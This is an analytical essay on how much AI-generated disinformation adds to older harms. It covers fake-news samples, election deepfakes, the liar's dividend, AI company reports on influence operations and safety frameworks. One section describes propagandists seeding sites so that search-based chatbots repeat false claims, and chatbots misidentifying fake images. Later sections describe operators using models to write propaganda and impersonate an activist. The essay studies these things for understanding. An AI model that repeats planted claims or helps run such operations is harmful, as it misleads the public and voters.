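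Suppose someone writes 1,000 versions of a fake report that a town's water is unsafe. Only ten versions find readers, reaching 200,000 people in total. If 5% of those readers believe the report, it misleads 10,000 people, and if 5% of those people stop drinking tap water, 500 people act on it. Writing 10,000 versions would mislead more people only if the extra versions also found readers. Simon, Altay and Mercier expect that most wouldn't, because few people want false news.

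### How much people make and see

Confirmed or suspected AI content was the subject of 24% of the fact checks that Full Fact, a leading British fact-checking charity, published between January 2025 and March 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. These figures come from *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, an October 2026 report by Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues that examines 112 of these items.

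The researchers found the 112 cases by searching Full Fact's website for articles that mentioned AI, adding some from the charity's internal records and removing irrelevant results by hand. The fact-checkers were certain in only 33 cases that AI had played a part, and almost certain in another 13. In some audio clips, the fake politician may have been a human impersonator.

Full Fact chooses claims that are spreading widely, could hurt people or concern public debate, and it checks some that Facebook and Instagram users report. The rise from 8% to 24% therefore measures a change in fact-checkers' work. The most likely explanation is that people are producing more AI content, but better detection tools, such as Google's invisible SynthID watermark, may also have helped fact-checkers recognize AI content they would once have missed.

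The 112 items had tens of millions of views between them, and 22 had at least a million each. A picture of a protest in Turkey had more than 11 million. A small audience can also matter if it includes journalists or politicians. A fake video of a Conservative MP defecting to Reform UK had only about 2,000 views, but it came up at Prime Minister's Questions in Parliament.

A much larger sample comes from X, whose Community Notes system lets users write corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's corrections. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, collected notes written between January 2021 and January 2026. They kept the notes that mentioned an image or video and were attached to posts still online, about 66,000 on images and 86,000 on videos. They used keywords and an AI model to sort the posts into three kinds. They checked 600 of the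 posts by hand and agreed with 87% to 95% of the labels, depending on the kind.

| Kind of post | Share of image notes | Virality ratio, images | Share of video notes | Virality ratio, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real media with a false caption | 60.2% | 0.91 | 75.6% | 0.97 |
| Edited media | 23.3% | 1.02 | 9.3% | 1.13 |
| AI-generated media | 16.3% | 1.56 | 12.8% | 1.25 |

The virality ratio is a category's share of the most popular posts (the top 1% each month by likes, reposts and replies) divided by its share of all posts in the sample. A ratio of 1 means that the category is as common among viral posts as in the whole sample. AI images made up about 16% of the image sample, so a ratio of 1.56 implies that they made up roughly a quarter of the viral posts.

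Most visual falsehoods in the sample were real pictures with false captions, which anyone can produce in seconds without AI. This supports the view that earlier tools already allowed the harm. But AI's share has been growing, which averages over several years don't show. The sample contains 1,524 AI images from 2023 and 5,520 from 2025, although Community Notes also expanded over the period. The number of notes often jumped after companies released new image and video generators.

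The virality ratios are harder to interpret because a post enters the sample only if someone writes a note about it. The median time to a first note was 11.3 hours for AI videos, compared with about 9 hours for real videos with false captions. If users tend to notice AI fakes only after they become popular, the sample will miss many unpopular ones and make AI content look more viral than it is. People also tended to like AI posts without replying or reposting, which may mean that many enjoyed a striking picture without caring whether it was real.

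Neither sample can show what share of all news is false and made with AI, because both projects started from items that somebody already suspected. To estimate that share, researchers would need a random sample of everything people saw, including accurate reports that nobody questioned. Both samples also consist mostly of pictures and videos, so they provide very little evidence about AI-written articles.

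### How much people believe

Early experiments on AI-written articles used models much weaker than today's. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert foreign propaganda campaigns and had GPT-3 write articles that made the same points. They then surveyed more than 8,000 Americans. Among people who read no article, 24% agreed with the propagandists' claim, compared with 47% of those who read the original article and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. A person could close this gap by improving GPT-3's instructions and picking its best articles.

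AI therefore nearly matched the propagandists with a fraction of the labour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several later studies in which AI matched human experts at writing persuasive text that readers could not reply to. AI's clear lead over skilled people has been in conversations. A false article from a current model is probably about as convincing as one from a good propagandist, so the main change is that more people can produce one.

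These experiments measured whether paid readers accepted an argument. Believing that a fabricated event happened is a different kind of mistake, and there is less evidence about it. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a test in which an AI system simulated readers and rated 2,000 AI-written false claims, along with claims that fact-checkers had examined. Even the best group of AI-written claims scored 0.19 points lower on a seven-point believability scale than matching fact-checked claims. But nobody knows whether people would have rated them the same way.

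People seem to need help spotting realistic fakes, but getting that help from a chatbot may make them worse at spotting fakes on their own. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, had 67 people judge news headlines with pictures, half of them real and half AI-made. Discussing an item with a chatbot that could search the web improved accuracy by 21% on average. After four weeks, however, participants judging new items without help were 15.3% less accurate than at the start, possibly because they had come to rely on the chatbot. The benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers had removed six of their original 55 items that the chatbot misjudged.

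Outside experiments, Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues estimated belief from people's replies. A fake video of a cruise ship dumping sewage had more than 1.8 million views, but the replies were overwhelmingly sceptical. The researchers judged that 24 of their 112 items could do little harm because too few people believed them. Replies are a rough guide, since someone who believes a video may scroll on without replying, but they do show that view counts are a poor measure of how many people were deceived.

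### What people do with a false belief

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that 46 of the 112 items could contribute to a specific harm, such as violence, fraud or damage to someone's health. The other 66 had little or no such potential. Besides the 24 that too few people believed, 17 were wrong only in a minor way. For example, an AI image of Nicolás Maduro in American custody was fake, but American forces had detained him. Another 19 were about trivial things, such as a sports car that survived the Los Angeles fires. People who believed the last six had no way or no reason to act on them. Many people believed a fake video of Hurricane Melissa, for example, but most of them lived far from the storm's path.

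The researchers judged each item's potential harm by looking at what similar claims had done before, and they acknowledge that proving an actual effect would take further research. For example, Elon Musk shared a fake image of masked men with axes in a Birmingham hospital, and it had more than 1.7 million views. The researchers think such an image could trigger or excuse violence, but they don't report that it did.

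A fake article about Martin Lewis, a British personal finance expert, came closer to a measurable effect. It promoted a cryptocurrency platform, and some replies suggested that readers intended to sign up. A larger supply of fakes is more dangerous when the harm, like fraud, needs only a few believers. If fakes persuade one viewer in 10,000, then 100 million extra views produce 10,000 potential victims, each of whom could lose their savings. By contrast, misleading 10,000 voters scattered across a country would rarely change an election.

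Experiments seldom observe what people do after believing something false. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes one attempt to get closer: participants wrote a social media post before and after talking to AI and rated how likely they would be to publish it, though these ratings record only what they said they would do.

### Election deepfakes and election advertising

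*‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024) explains why AI did not define the 2024 US campaign, although many people had expected that year's elections to reveal the danger. Just before New Hampshire's primary, voters received an automated call that imitated President Biden's voice. The article says the US communications regulator banned AI-generated voices in such calls within days. Tuquero, who covers misinformation for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, said again in 2026 that AI had not been the main source of false claims in 2024 (Capital News Service, *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI*, 2026).

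Kapoor and Narayanan tested the same idea case by case in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), using a database that the magazine *Wired* compiled during that year's elections around the world. Half of the 78 examples were not meant to deceive anyone. For the rest, they estimated that hiring a video editor or a voice actor to make similar content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

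This is good evidence that AI was not essential to the fakes of 2024. But a few hundred dollars per fake is a much bigger obstacle to someone who wants many fakes than to someone who wants one. At $300 each, 500 fakes would cost $150,000. The finding also reflects the tools of 2024, which have since improved.

AI was far more visible in the US midterms of November 2026. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party.

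In the spring, researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, began counting political ads that use AI. They had found 33 by May and 164 by early September. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that they looked for disclaimers and news reports about AI and had staff watch for it. They call the result an undercount because good AI footage can go unnoticed. By 11 October they had found 220 videos, backed by more than $137 million in spending, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

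Campaigns paid these sums to show the advertisements, not to make them. The sums average about $620,000 per video, so any savings from generating a scene instead of filming it were probably small by comparison. Without AI, campaigns might have spent much of the same money showing ordinary advertisements. The rise shows how quickly campaigns adopted AI imagery, but not that AI made reaching voters cheaper.

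An AI advertisement isn't necessarily false news either. Viewers of an open campaign advertisement can usually tell which side wants their vote, while the purpose of false news is hidden because it is presented as a report. More than 70% of the 220 videos had no disclosure that AI was used, but this figure doesn't measure how many were deceptive, because Wesleyan's researchers also counted uses of AI as minor as a stock shot of a handshake.

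Some openly partisan advertisements were still deceptive. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for Senate in Texas, ran one in which an AI version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave a speech the real Talarico never gave. Another showed a Democratic Senate candidate laughing at cards with slogans such as "Death to America", according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Without AI, a campaign would have needed a lookalike, a voice actor and a film crew to stage these scenes. The argument that AI fakes have cheap non-AI equivalents therefore looks weaker for video in 2026 than it did for the typical fake of 2024.

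More than 30 US states had passed laws on AI in political advertising by June 2026, most commonly to require labels, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. Viewers can learn from a label that the footage is artificial, but not whether the candidate ever said anything like it.

It is very hard to tell whether the advertisements changed votes. Talarico was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, and he won. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported after the election that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. Republicans lost races at many levels of government, so Talarico's victory is weak evidence that the fakes had no effect. He might have won by more without them. A better test would show the advertisements only in some randomly chosen areas.

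In a poll before the election, 43% of voters said that AI advertisements had fooled them (Rafferty, 2026, *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign*). That figure can't measure how many people were misled, because anyone still fooled would not know it, and those who answered yes had already discovered the mistake, or thought they had.

Future campaigns may target AI advertisements more precisely. According to Javaid (2026, *Postmortem of AI ads*), the data AI companies gathered during the campaign will help them reach very specific audiences. But if the results of experiments on chatbots also apply to advertisements, tailoring a message to a person's profile adds little to its effect.

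An advertisement may also sway people who know it is fake. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor points out that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave viewers with negative feelings even if they know it never happened. Cartoonists have relied on this for centuries, and AI may strengthen the effect by making the scene look real.

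### Dismissing true evidence as AI-made

Fakes can also help people deny real evidence against them. If a hidden camera films a mayor taking a bribe, he can claim that the video is AI-generated, and each convincing fake that voters have seen makes his claim more plausible. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend. The legal scholar Nathaniel Persily told Axios that this worries him more than people believing fakes.

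*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested whether politicians can regain support by falsely calling a real scandal misinformation. More than 15,000 American adults read about a real political scandal or watched a video of it, and some then read such a denial from the politician. The denial won back some support among people who had read about the scandal, but it was largely ineffective among those who had watched the video.

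The reassuring video result may be out of date, because the experiments took place before realistic AI video was common, when a recording was much better proof than it is now. The result for written stories may have little to do with AI, since politicians were already dismissing accurate reports as fake news. Isolating what AI adds would require repeating the experiments with current viewers and comparing the excuse "it's AI" with an ordinary denial.

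Detection software could settle some disputes if it were reliable. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six systems on about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-generated. The best system was right only 70% of the time. The share of AI images that each system caught also fell as generators improved. Gemma 3, which caught the most overall, caught 82% of those from early 2023 but 62% of those from late 2025.

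The opposite error, labelling a real image as AI-generated, matters more for the liar's dividend. Each of the six systems made this error on between 15% and 31% of the authentic images. If their errors were independent, at least one system would mislabel a given real photograph about 83% of the time. Their errors probably overlap, so the true figure is lower, but someone who wants to discredit a real photograph could still often find a detector that labels it AI-generated.

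Some researchers fear a more general loss of trust. Travis Ridout, who helps run the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that voters who can no longer tell what is real may be tempted to stop believing anything. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues count all 94 of their substantially false items as giving the public another reason for distrust, including those with no other likely effect. But they assumed this effect as part of their method and did not measure anyone's trust.

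Warnings about fakes may also cause some of the distrust. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite a 2024 American study that found that alarming talk about disinformation reduced people's satisfaction with democracy. If such warnings do add to distrust, exaggerating the number of AI fakes may help a politician who calls a real recording fake.

### False claims that chatbots repeat

A false news site used to need human readers to mislead people, but now it may be enough for a chatbot to repeat the site's claims. Many chatbots answer questions about recent events by searching the web and summarizing what they find. If a site invents an event and hardly anyone else has written about it, the chatbot may repeat the site's version, and the user may never see the site or know that it has a bad reputation.

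The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish millions of articles but have few readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, questioned ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. NewsGuard and others suspected that the network's articles were written for AI systems, a practice now known as "LLM grooming".

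Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In their test of four chatbots, only 5% of answers repeated disinformation. Another 8% or so referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the claims were unverified or disputed. They concluded that chatbots cite such sites mainly when reliable sources have published nothing on the subject, and that successful manipulation is not needed to explain the results.

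The two tests used different questions. NewsGuard chose claims that the network had promoted, and in some prompts it treated a claim as true or asked for an article based on it. A third is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often chatbots of that time gave false answers under pressure, but not of how often an ordinary user would get one. Even if Alyukov and colleagues are right about the cause, a propagandist could exploit the gaps by inventing stories that no reliable source has covered yet.

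More recent evidence fits this explanation. Between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots on common election falsehoods, such as claims of rigged voting machines. Ahmed (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently rejected these claims. Reliable sources have debunked them many times, so chatbots have many corrections to draw on. But most of the chatbots could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, sometimes even when they had made the material themselves.

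That weakness has already misled people looking for the truth. Fake pictures circulated online after a knife attack on a train in eastern England in November 2025. According to a fact check that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite, X's chatbot Grok and the AI summaries in Google's image search tool, Lens, both described the fakes as pictures of the attack. These errors were malfunctions, but anyone who spreads fakes deliberately can benefit from them.

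Many people could receive false claims this way. In an American survey that Xinhua describes, one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and about twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary. Only 1% called AI their most credible source. Political consultants have noticed, and groups on both the left and the right now study how chatbots describe candidates and which sources they cite. That knowledge can help campaigns publish accurate information that chatbots will find, but it can also help propagandists place false claims.

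People may also give AI's judgements a lot of weight. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) reports a 1,000-person experiment in which AI-generated credibility scores affected how people judged political news more than likes and shares did. The scores also reduced the influence of party loyalty, which is welcome when the scores are accurate. The same influence would be harmful if an AI system endorsed a false story, although people may respond differently to a chatbot's answer than to a score beside a headline.

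The argument that demand limits false news is weakest for chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot an honest question isn't looking for a conspiracy theory and may never visit an unreliable site, but the chatbot could still mislead them by repeating an article that has no human readers. This was much less likely when people had to choose a page from a list of search results. Nobody outside the AI companies can say how often it happens, because only the companies can see most users' questions and the chatbots' replies.

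## What recorded influence operations gained from AI

AI companies don't publish their users' conversations, so their reports on some of the influence operations they catch are the most direct public record of how propagandists use language models outside experiments. In most of these cases, the operators used AI for much of the writing or office work, but the size of their audience depended on people and outlets they already controlled or managed to fool.

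### What an AI company and a social network can see

An AI company can see an influence operation while its operators are still preparing it, because they ask a model to plan a campaign, translate an article or write a report for their boss, and often explain what the work is for. The company can sometimes ban them before they publish anything. But Anthropic acknowledges that it can no longer see an operation once it goes live, and has to rely on public research and other companies' data to learn what happened.

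The company that runs a social network sees which accounts post the material, how closely they coordinate and how many people respond. It usually notices an operation only once the posts are circulating, and it may not be able to tell whether a person or a model wrote them.

Even several companies together may see only part of an operation. One person in Bangladesh used Claude to write fake news in Bengali and descriptions of pictures to accompany it. Claude couldn't make the pictures, so Anthropic thinks the operator took the descriptions to other companies' models. The operation's videos then appeared on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok.

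### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale to rate how far an operation spread. Ben Nimmo, who now investigates influence operations for OpenAI, published it through the Brookings Institution in 2020.

| Category | How far the operation spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without reaching outsiders |
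| Three | Several platforms, with some signs of reaching real audiences |
| Four | Beyond social media, into news outlets or broadcasting |
| Five | A politician, celebrity or other prominent person amplifies it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

A false rumour about a town's water would be in Category One while it stayed in a single Facebook group. It would reach Category Four if the local radio station reported it as news, Five if a member of parliament repeated it and Six if the council shut off the supply.

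The scale measures spread, not persuasion, so it can miss the damage done by a lie told privately to the right official. The companies also apply its categories differently. OpenAI describes Category Three as including some signs of a real audience, but Anthropic gave that rating to the Bangladeshi operation despite finding no evidence of reach beyond the accounts that posted the videos. A difference between Categories Two and Three may therefore mean little, though a difference between Two and Four is harder to attribute to inconsistent rating.

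### Seventy websites and one radio station

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations. Claude produced a steady supply of political material in two of them, but only one of the two already had an audience.

Anthropic traced the first to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency that ran about 70 websites made to look like independent local newsrooms, with invented journalists. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the stories. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalists' work, adding a political slant. It sometimes slanted the same story in opposite ways for different countries, which suggests that the agency was working for paying clients. Anthropic suspected that at least one client had a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but could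 not identify any of the clients.

The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Someone rewriting five articles every working day would need about seven years to produce that many, and would have to know all the languages. Most of the articles drew little visible engagement, however, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Two.

Anthropic says it stopped the network before it could build a real audience. That may be true, but the sites were already publishing on 11 September 2025, and the report covers operations the company disrupted from December onward. The agency's very large supply of articles therefore attracted few readers for at least eleven weeks.

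In the second operation, a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to turn talking points into daily scripts and posts that praised the government and Russia and attacked France. Radio Lengo Songo broadcast the material on 98.9 FM, and local news outlets and Telegram channels also carried it. Anthropic rated this operation Category Four.

According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, created and funded the radio station in 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared. AI did not bring the station its listeners. The operators also got material onto the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian state training programme for foreign journalists. A language model could write the scripts, but it could not provide a radio frequency or anything the broadcaster wanted in return.

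The comparison is imperfect because the two operations had different purposes and audiences. Anthropic also gives no listening figures, so the rating shows only that the material went on air, not how many people heard or believed it. But the same contrast appears in Anthropic's other cases. The widest real audiences came through state media, including Russian outlets where four people used Claude as a kind of sub-editor. One of them worked for a state-owned outlet and prepared captions and voice-over scripts, some of which went on air. A Kenyan marketer had Claude write political tweets in batches of 50, but they reached nobody outside the network, and the operation stayed in Category One.

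### A research centre with unwitting staff

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two operations that hid behind seemingly independent people and organizations. The first was Russian and targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The operators used the invented name Mia Clark to run the Social Research Center, which claimed to study India's relations with the region.

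The centre had real employees, who appear to have done their research in good faith, with no idea that they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that the centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. Others could meet and check these employees, which would not have been possible if the centre had consisted only of generated text.

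The operation's greatest success started with a forged email. In reports to their superiors, the operators described posing as an education authority in Peru and telling schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera as a fighter for independence, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news report about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

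OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level. But according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material. The Bandera story spread because a school believed an email, reporters covered a real event and a politician reacted to an old grievance.

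AI-made material had some effect elsewhere in the operation. ChatGPT helped produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these circulated online, and at least some of the operation's false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

Operators used this kind of front before language models could write their reports. OpenAI compared the centre to a fake news outlet that Russian operatives ran in 2020. The outlet's freelancers also did not know who they were writing for.

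### Seven journalists who did not exist

The second operation, from Iran, used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles by seven invented authors in about a dozen outlets, dating from July 2025 to October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though that doesn't show how many people read the articles.

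One of the authors posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before publication. Four others had more success with the British site Middle East Monitor, which published at least 21 of their articles, according to NBC News reporting that NPR cites.

The same operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. Both efforts had the same operators and the same AI, so access to AI can't explain the gap. This comparison is as close as the public record comes to isolating the effect of an outlet, though a long article also takes more care than a comment.

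AI may still have helped the articles get into those outlets. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets. A good editor could also have fixed the English, but the operators would have had to find one willing to work for them and keep quiet.

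OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a Chinese actor who also placed long articles hostile to the United States in mainstream Latin American outlets. If editors used to reject such articles partly because of clumsy writing, that check is now weaker. They can still ask for a video call, check references or look for the writer's earlier work.

### Why the ratings rose

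None of the operations in OpenAI's first such report, in May 2024, rated above Category Two, according to The Decoder. Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) at the time that AI helped operators write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, distribution.

The Category Five operation used AI mostly for paperwork, so the jump from Category Two to Category Five does not show that AI propaganda had become far more powerful, although models did improve a great deal in those years. After exposing 30 covert operations in two and a half years, OpenAI concluded that operations that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This agrees with Nimmo's judgement in 2024, but he works for OpenAI.

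An operator's experience may also matter more than the model. Anthropic linked the operator in Bangui to Politology, an influence organization that grew out of the Wagner network. OpenAI found signs that Politology was connected to the Latin American operation, but could not establish that Politology ran it. If it did, one organization with money, local contacts and years of practice ran both the Category Four radio operation and the Category Five one. According to Lautman, All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. The French agency used the same products, with very different results.

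### The staff that AI replaced

AI most clearly helped operators by doing work they would otherwise have given to staff, most visibly writing. One person in Bangladesh used AI to generate at least 1,500 headlines and 300 detailed false stories, aimed at rural supporters of a party that had lost power. A small newsroom could have produced as much without AI.

AI also replaced translators. Three Iranian state-aligned operations worked in six languages, including Urdu, Malay and Spanish, and planned to expand to 20. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan material into articles in Russian. When few of a government's propagandists speak a language well, AI translation may be a larger change than faster writing in their own language.

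The operations also used AI for office work, which was less expected. In Bangui, Claude drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. It also wrote job descriptions, graded employees' articles against set criteria and recommended whom to keep and whom to dismiss. The Iranian operations used it to write manuals, campaign plans and plans for the funeral of Iran's Supreme Leader. Anthropic thinks this work would otherwise have taken a fully staffed office. The people behind the accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) used ChatGPT to polish their work reports, much as the Russians in Latin America did. Linvill remarked that the Russian employees were looking for a shortcut, as many people do at work.

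Saving office labour can make an operation cheaper without making its propaganda better. The savings may matter more over time if operators use the extra money or hours to find outlets and contacts. It is unclear from the public cases whether any of them did.

Some operators copied articles instead of generating them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described accounts that used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel with an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some with the wrong author's name. The accounts mainly used ChatGPT to write social media posts that linked to the institute's site.

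The institute appeared authoritative because it listed real scholars as its experts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, found one academic who learned that she was on the site only when he contacted her, and another who denied any connection to it. Some of the listed experts had died before the institute existed. The institute insists that it is a legitimate think tank and that other people's use of its work does not prove coordination. OpenAI could not determine how the institute's representatives in Israel were connected to the operators in Russia. It put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three because most posts got few views but the associated Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

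Goldstein and colleagues predicted in 2023 that cheaper writing would favour firms that sell influence campaigns, and several recorded operators fit that description. Besides the French agency, an Istanbul technology company sold a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, with about a thousand fake accounts. The Kenyan marketer used the same approach to promote shops, and OpenAI thought the Iranian article campaign looked like work for hire. Such firms let clients buy campaigns they could not run themselves, but they existed before language models, and nobody has counted them well enough to show that AI has increased their number.

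### Small audiences that the scale misses

The case closest to a new ability has one of the lower ratings. People whom Anthropic linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then imitate his style in live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

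A skilled impersonator could do this without AI, but would have to learn the activist's way of writing and keep it up in every exchange. Anthropic rated the wider operation Category Two because its public material spread only through the network's own channels. The rating does not measure whether the private conversations changed anyone's mind. People who think they are hearing from a friend may be easier to persuade than the participants in experiments, who were talking to a stranger or a chatbot.

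In another case, Anthropic concluded with high confidence that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood. The operator had Claude write testimony that would not mention the UAE, for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. A human ghostwriter could easily have written it. The potential harm was that the few diplomats in the audience might take the witnesses for independent voices. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three because of its social media activity, which has little to do with that harm.

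### Gaps and biases in company reports

Companies choose which cases to publish, so Anthropic's eight published ratings (one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four) can't show how often AI-assisted operations fail. A company might leave out hundreds of dull campaigns that nobody saw, or fail to detect successful ones.

Records from other sources have different gaps. An early review, *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal et al., 2024), analysed about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Most required little technical skill, and the most common tactics included imitating real people and faking evidence. Media reports are good at capturing fakes that the public has seen, but they would rarely reveal that an operation used a chatbot to write employment contracts or reports to headquarters. AI companies kept finding such uses two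 years later. The two records may therefore differ as much because of who compiled them as because of any change in misuse.

Early bans make the effects harder to judge. If a company closes an account before a campaign starts, the campaign reaches nobody, however well it might have done. Campaigns that spread widely are also more likely to attract investigators, which biases the record in the other direction. Anthropic found the Central African operation through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, which was already studying the network.

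Operators who run open-weight models on their own computers leave no conversations for a company to read. Their posts may still expose them, but outsiders would have trouble finding out how they used AI. The published cases probably overrepresent careless operators, such as the Russians who, according to several reports, described their work to ChatGPT.

Even those reports are unreliable. OpenAI found that the Russians took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and warned against taking their claims of impact at face value. The Malaysian platform's dashboard showed millions of likes and views for one official's account. But the platform existed partly to generate such figures artificially, and Anthropic could not verify them.

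AI companies are also reporting on their own products, so they have reasons to show that they catch offenders and to play down what the offenders gained. OpenAI said the October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", a conclusion that favours the company. Anthropic more often stresses how many employees Claude replaced, which could also help to promote Claude. A company may have a stake in the subject of the propaganda as well. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI, which wants to build data centres in the United States, was not neutral when it exposed fake American accounts that opposed them. But OpenAI did not claim that foreign accounts were driving the opposition, and it rated those campaigns only One and Two.

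The companies can also contradict themselves. In its overview, Anthropic describes the ghost-written testimony as delivered in a live session of the Human Rights Council, but in its account of the case it says it can't confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience.

Journalists and other outsiders have confirmed some of the facts, such as the school event in Peru and the misuse of scholars' names. But they can't check most of what the companies report about the conversations, or observe how the same operators would have managed without AI. To measure what difference AI made, researchers would need to follow an operation from before it adopted AI until well after, as Wack and colleagues did with one Russian-linked site, and count its readers as well as its articles.

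## How companies and governments decide which misuse counts as new

Researchers have not yet agreed on which harms are distinctive to AI, but AI companies and governments already have to decide which harms justify delaying or restricting a model. Their safety rules therefore rest on provisional answers about which harms are distinctive, and those answers differ.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has described how its members choose risks for their safety frameworks. These are published policies that name dangerous abilities and the safeguards a company will add if a model acquires them. The Forum thinks frameworks suit risks with four features:

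- **Heightened marginal risk:** the model adds danger beyond existing tools such as search engines.
- **Severity and scale:** the harm could affect many people or cost tens of billions of dollars.
- **Credibility:** someone can describe a realistic path to the harm, even an unlikely one.
- **Velocity and irreversibility:** the harm could arrive too suddenly to stop or be impossible to undo.

A harm that already exists can meet the first condition. The Forum's example is a model that lets low-skilled people build chemical weapons that only well-resourced states could build before. Its members largely agree on including weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and AI systems that act dangerously on their own. Doxxing, manipulation and false news are not among these areas of agreement.

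### New compared with what?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar list of conditions, including that the harm must be "net new". OpenAI means that nobody could bring about the outcome with existing tools, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". This definition is broad enough to cover an old harm that has become cheaper or more common, as well as an ability that is new to a particular person. Unmasking thousands of anonymous accounts for a few dollars each would probably qualify.

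OpenAI also distinguishes changes of degree from changes of kind. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps people with basic technical training make known threats. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

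The baseline for the High threshold in biology is the set of tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Other companies used different baselines. According to the Frontier Model Forum's account of the 2025 frameworks, Anthropic used a fixed baseline of 2023 when it first assessed a model's risk, while Microsoft compared a model with the tools available at the time, including open-weight models. Meta asked whether a model enabled outcomes that people could not achieve with existing resources, including other advanced models.

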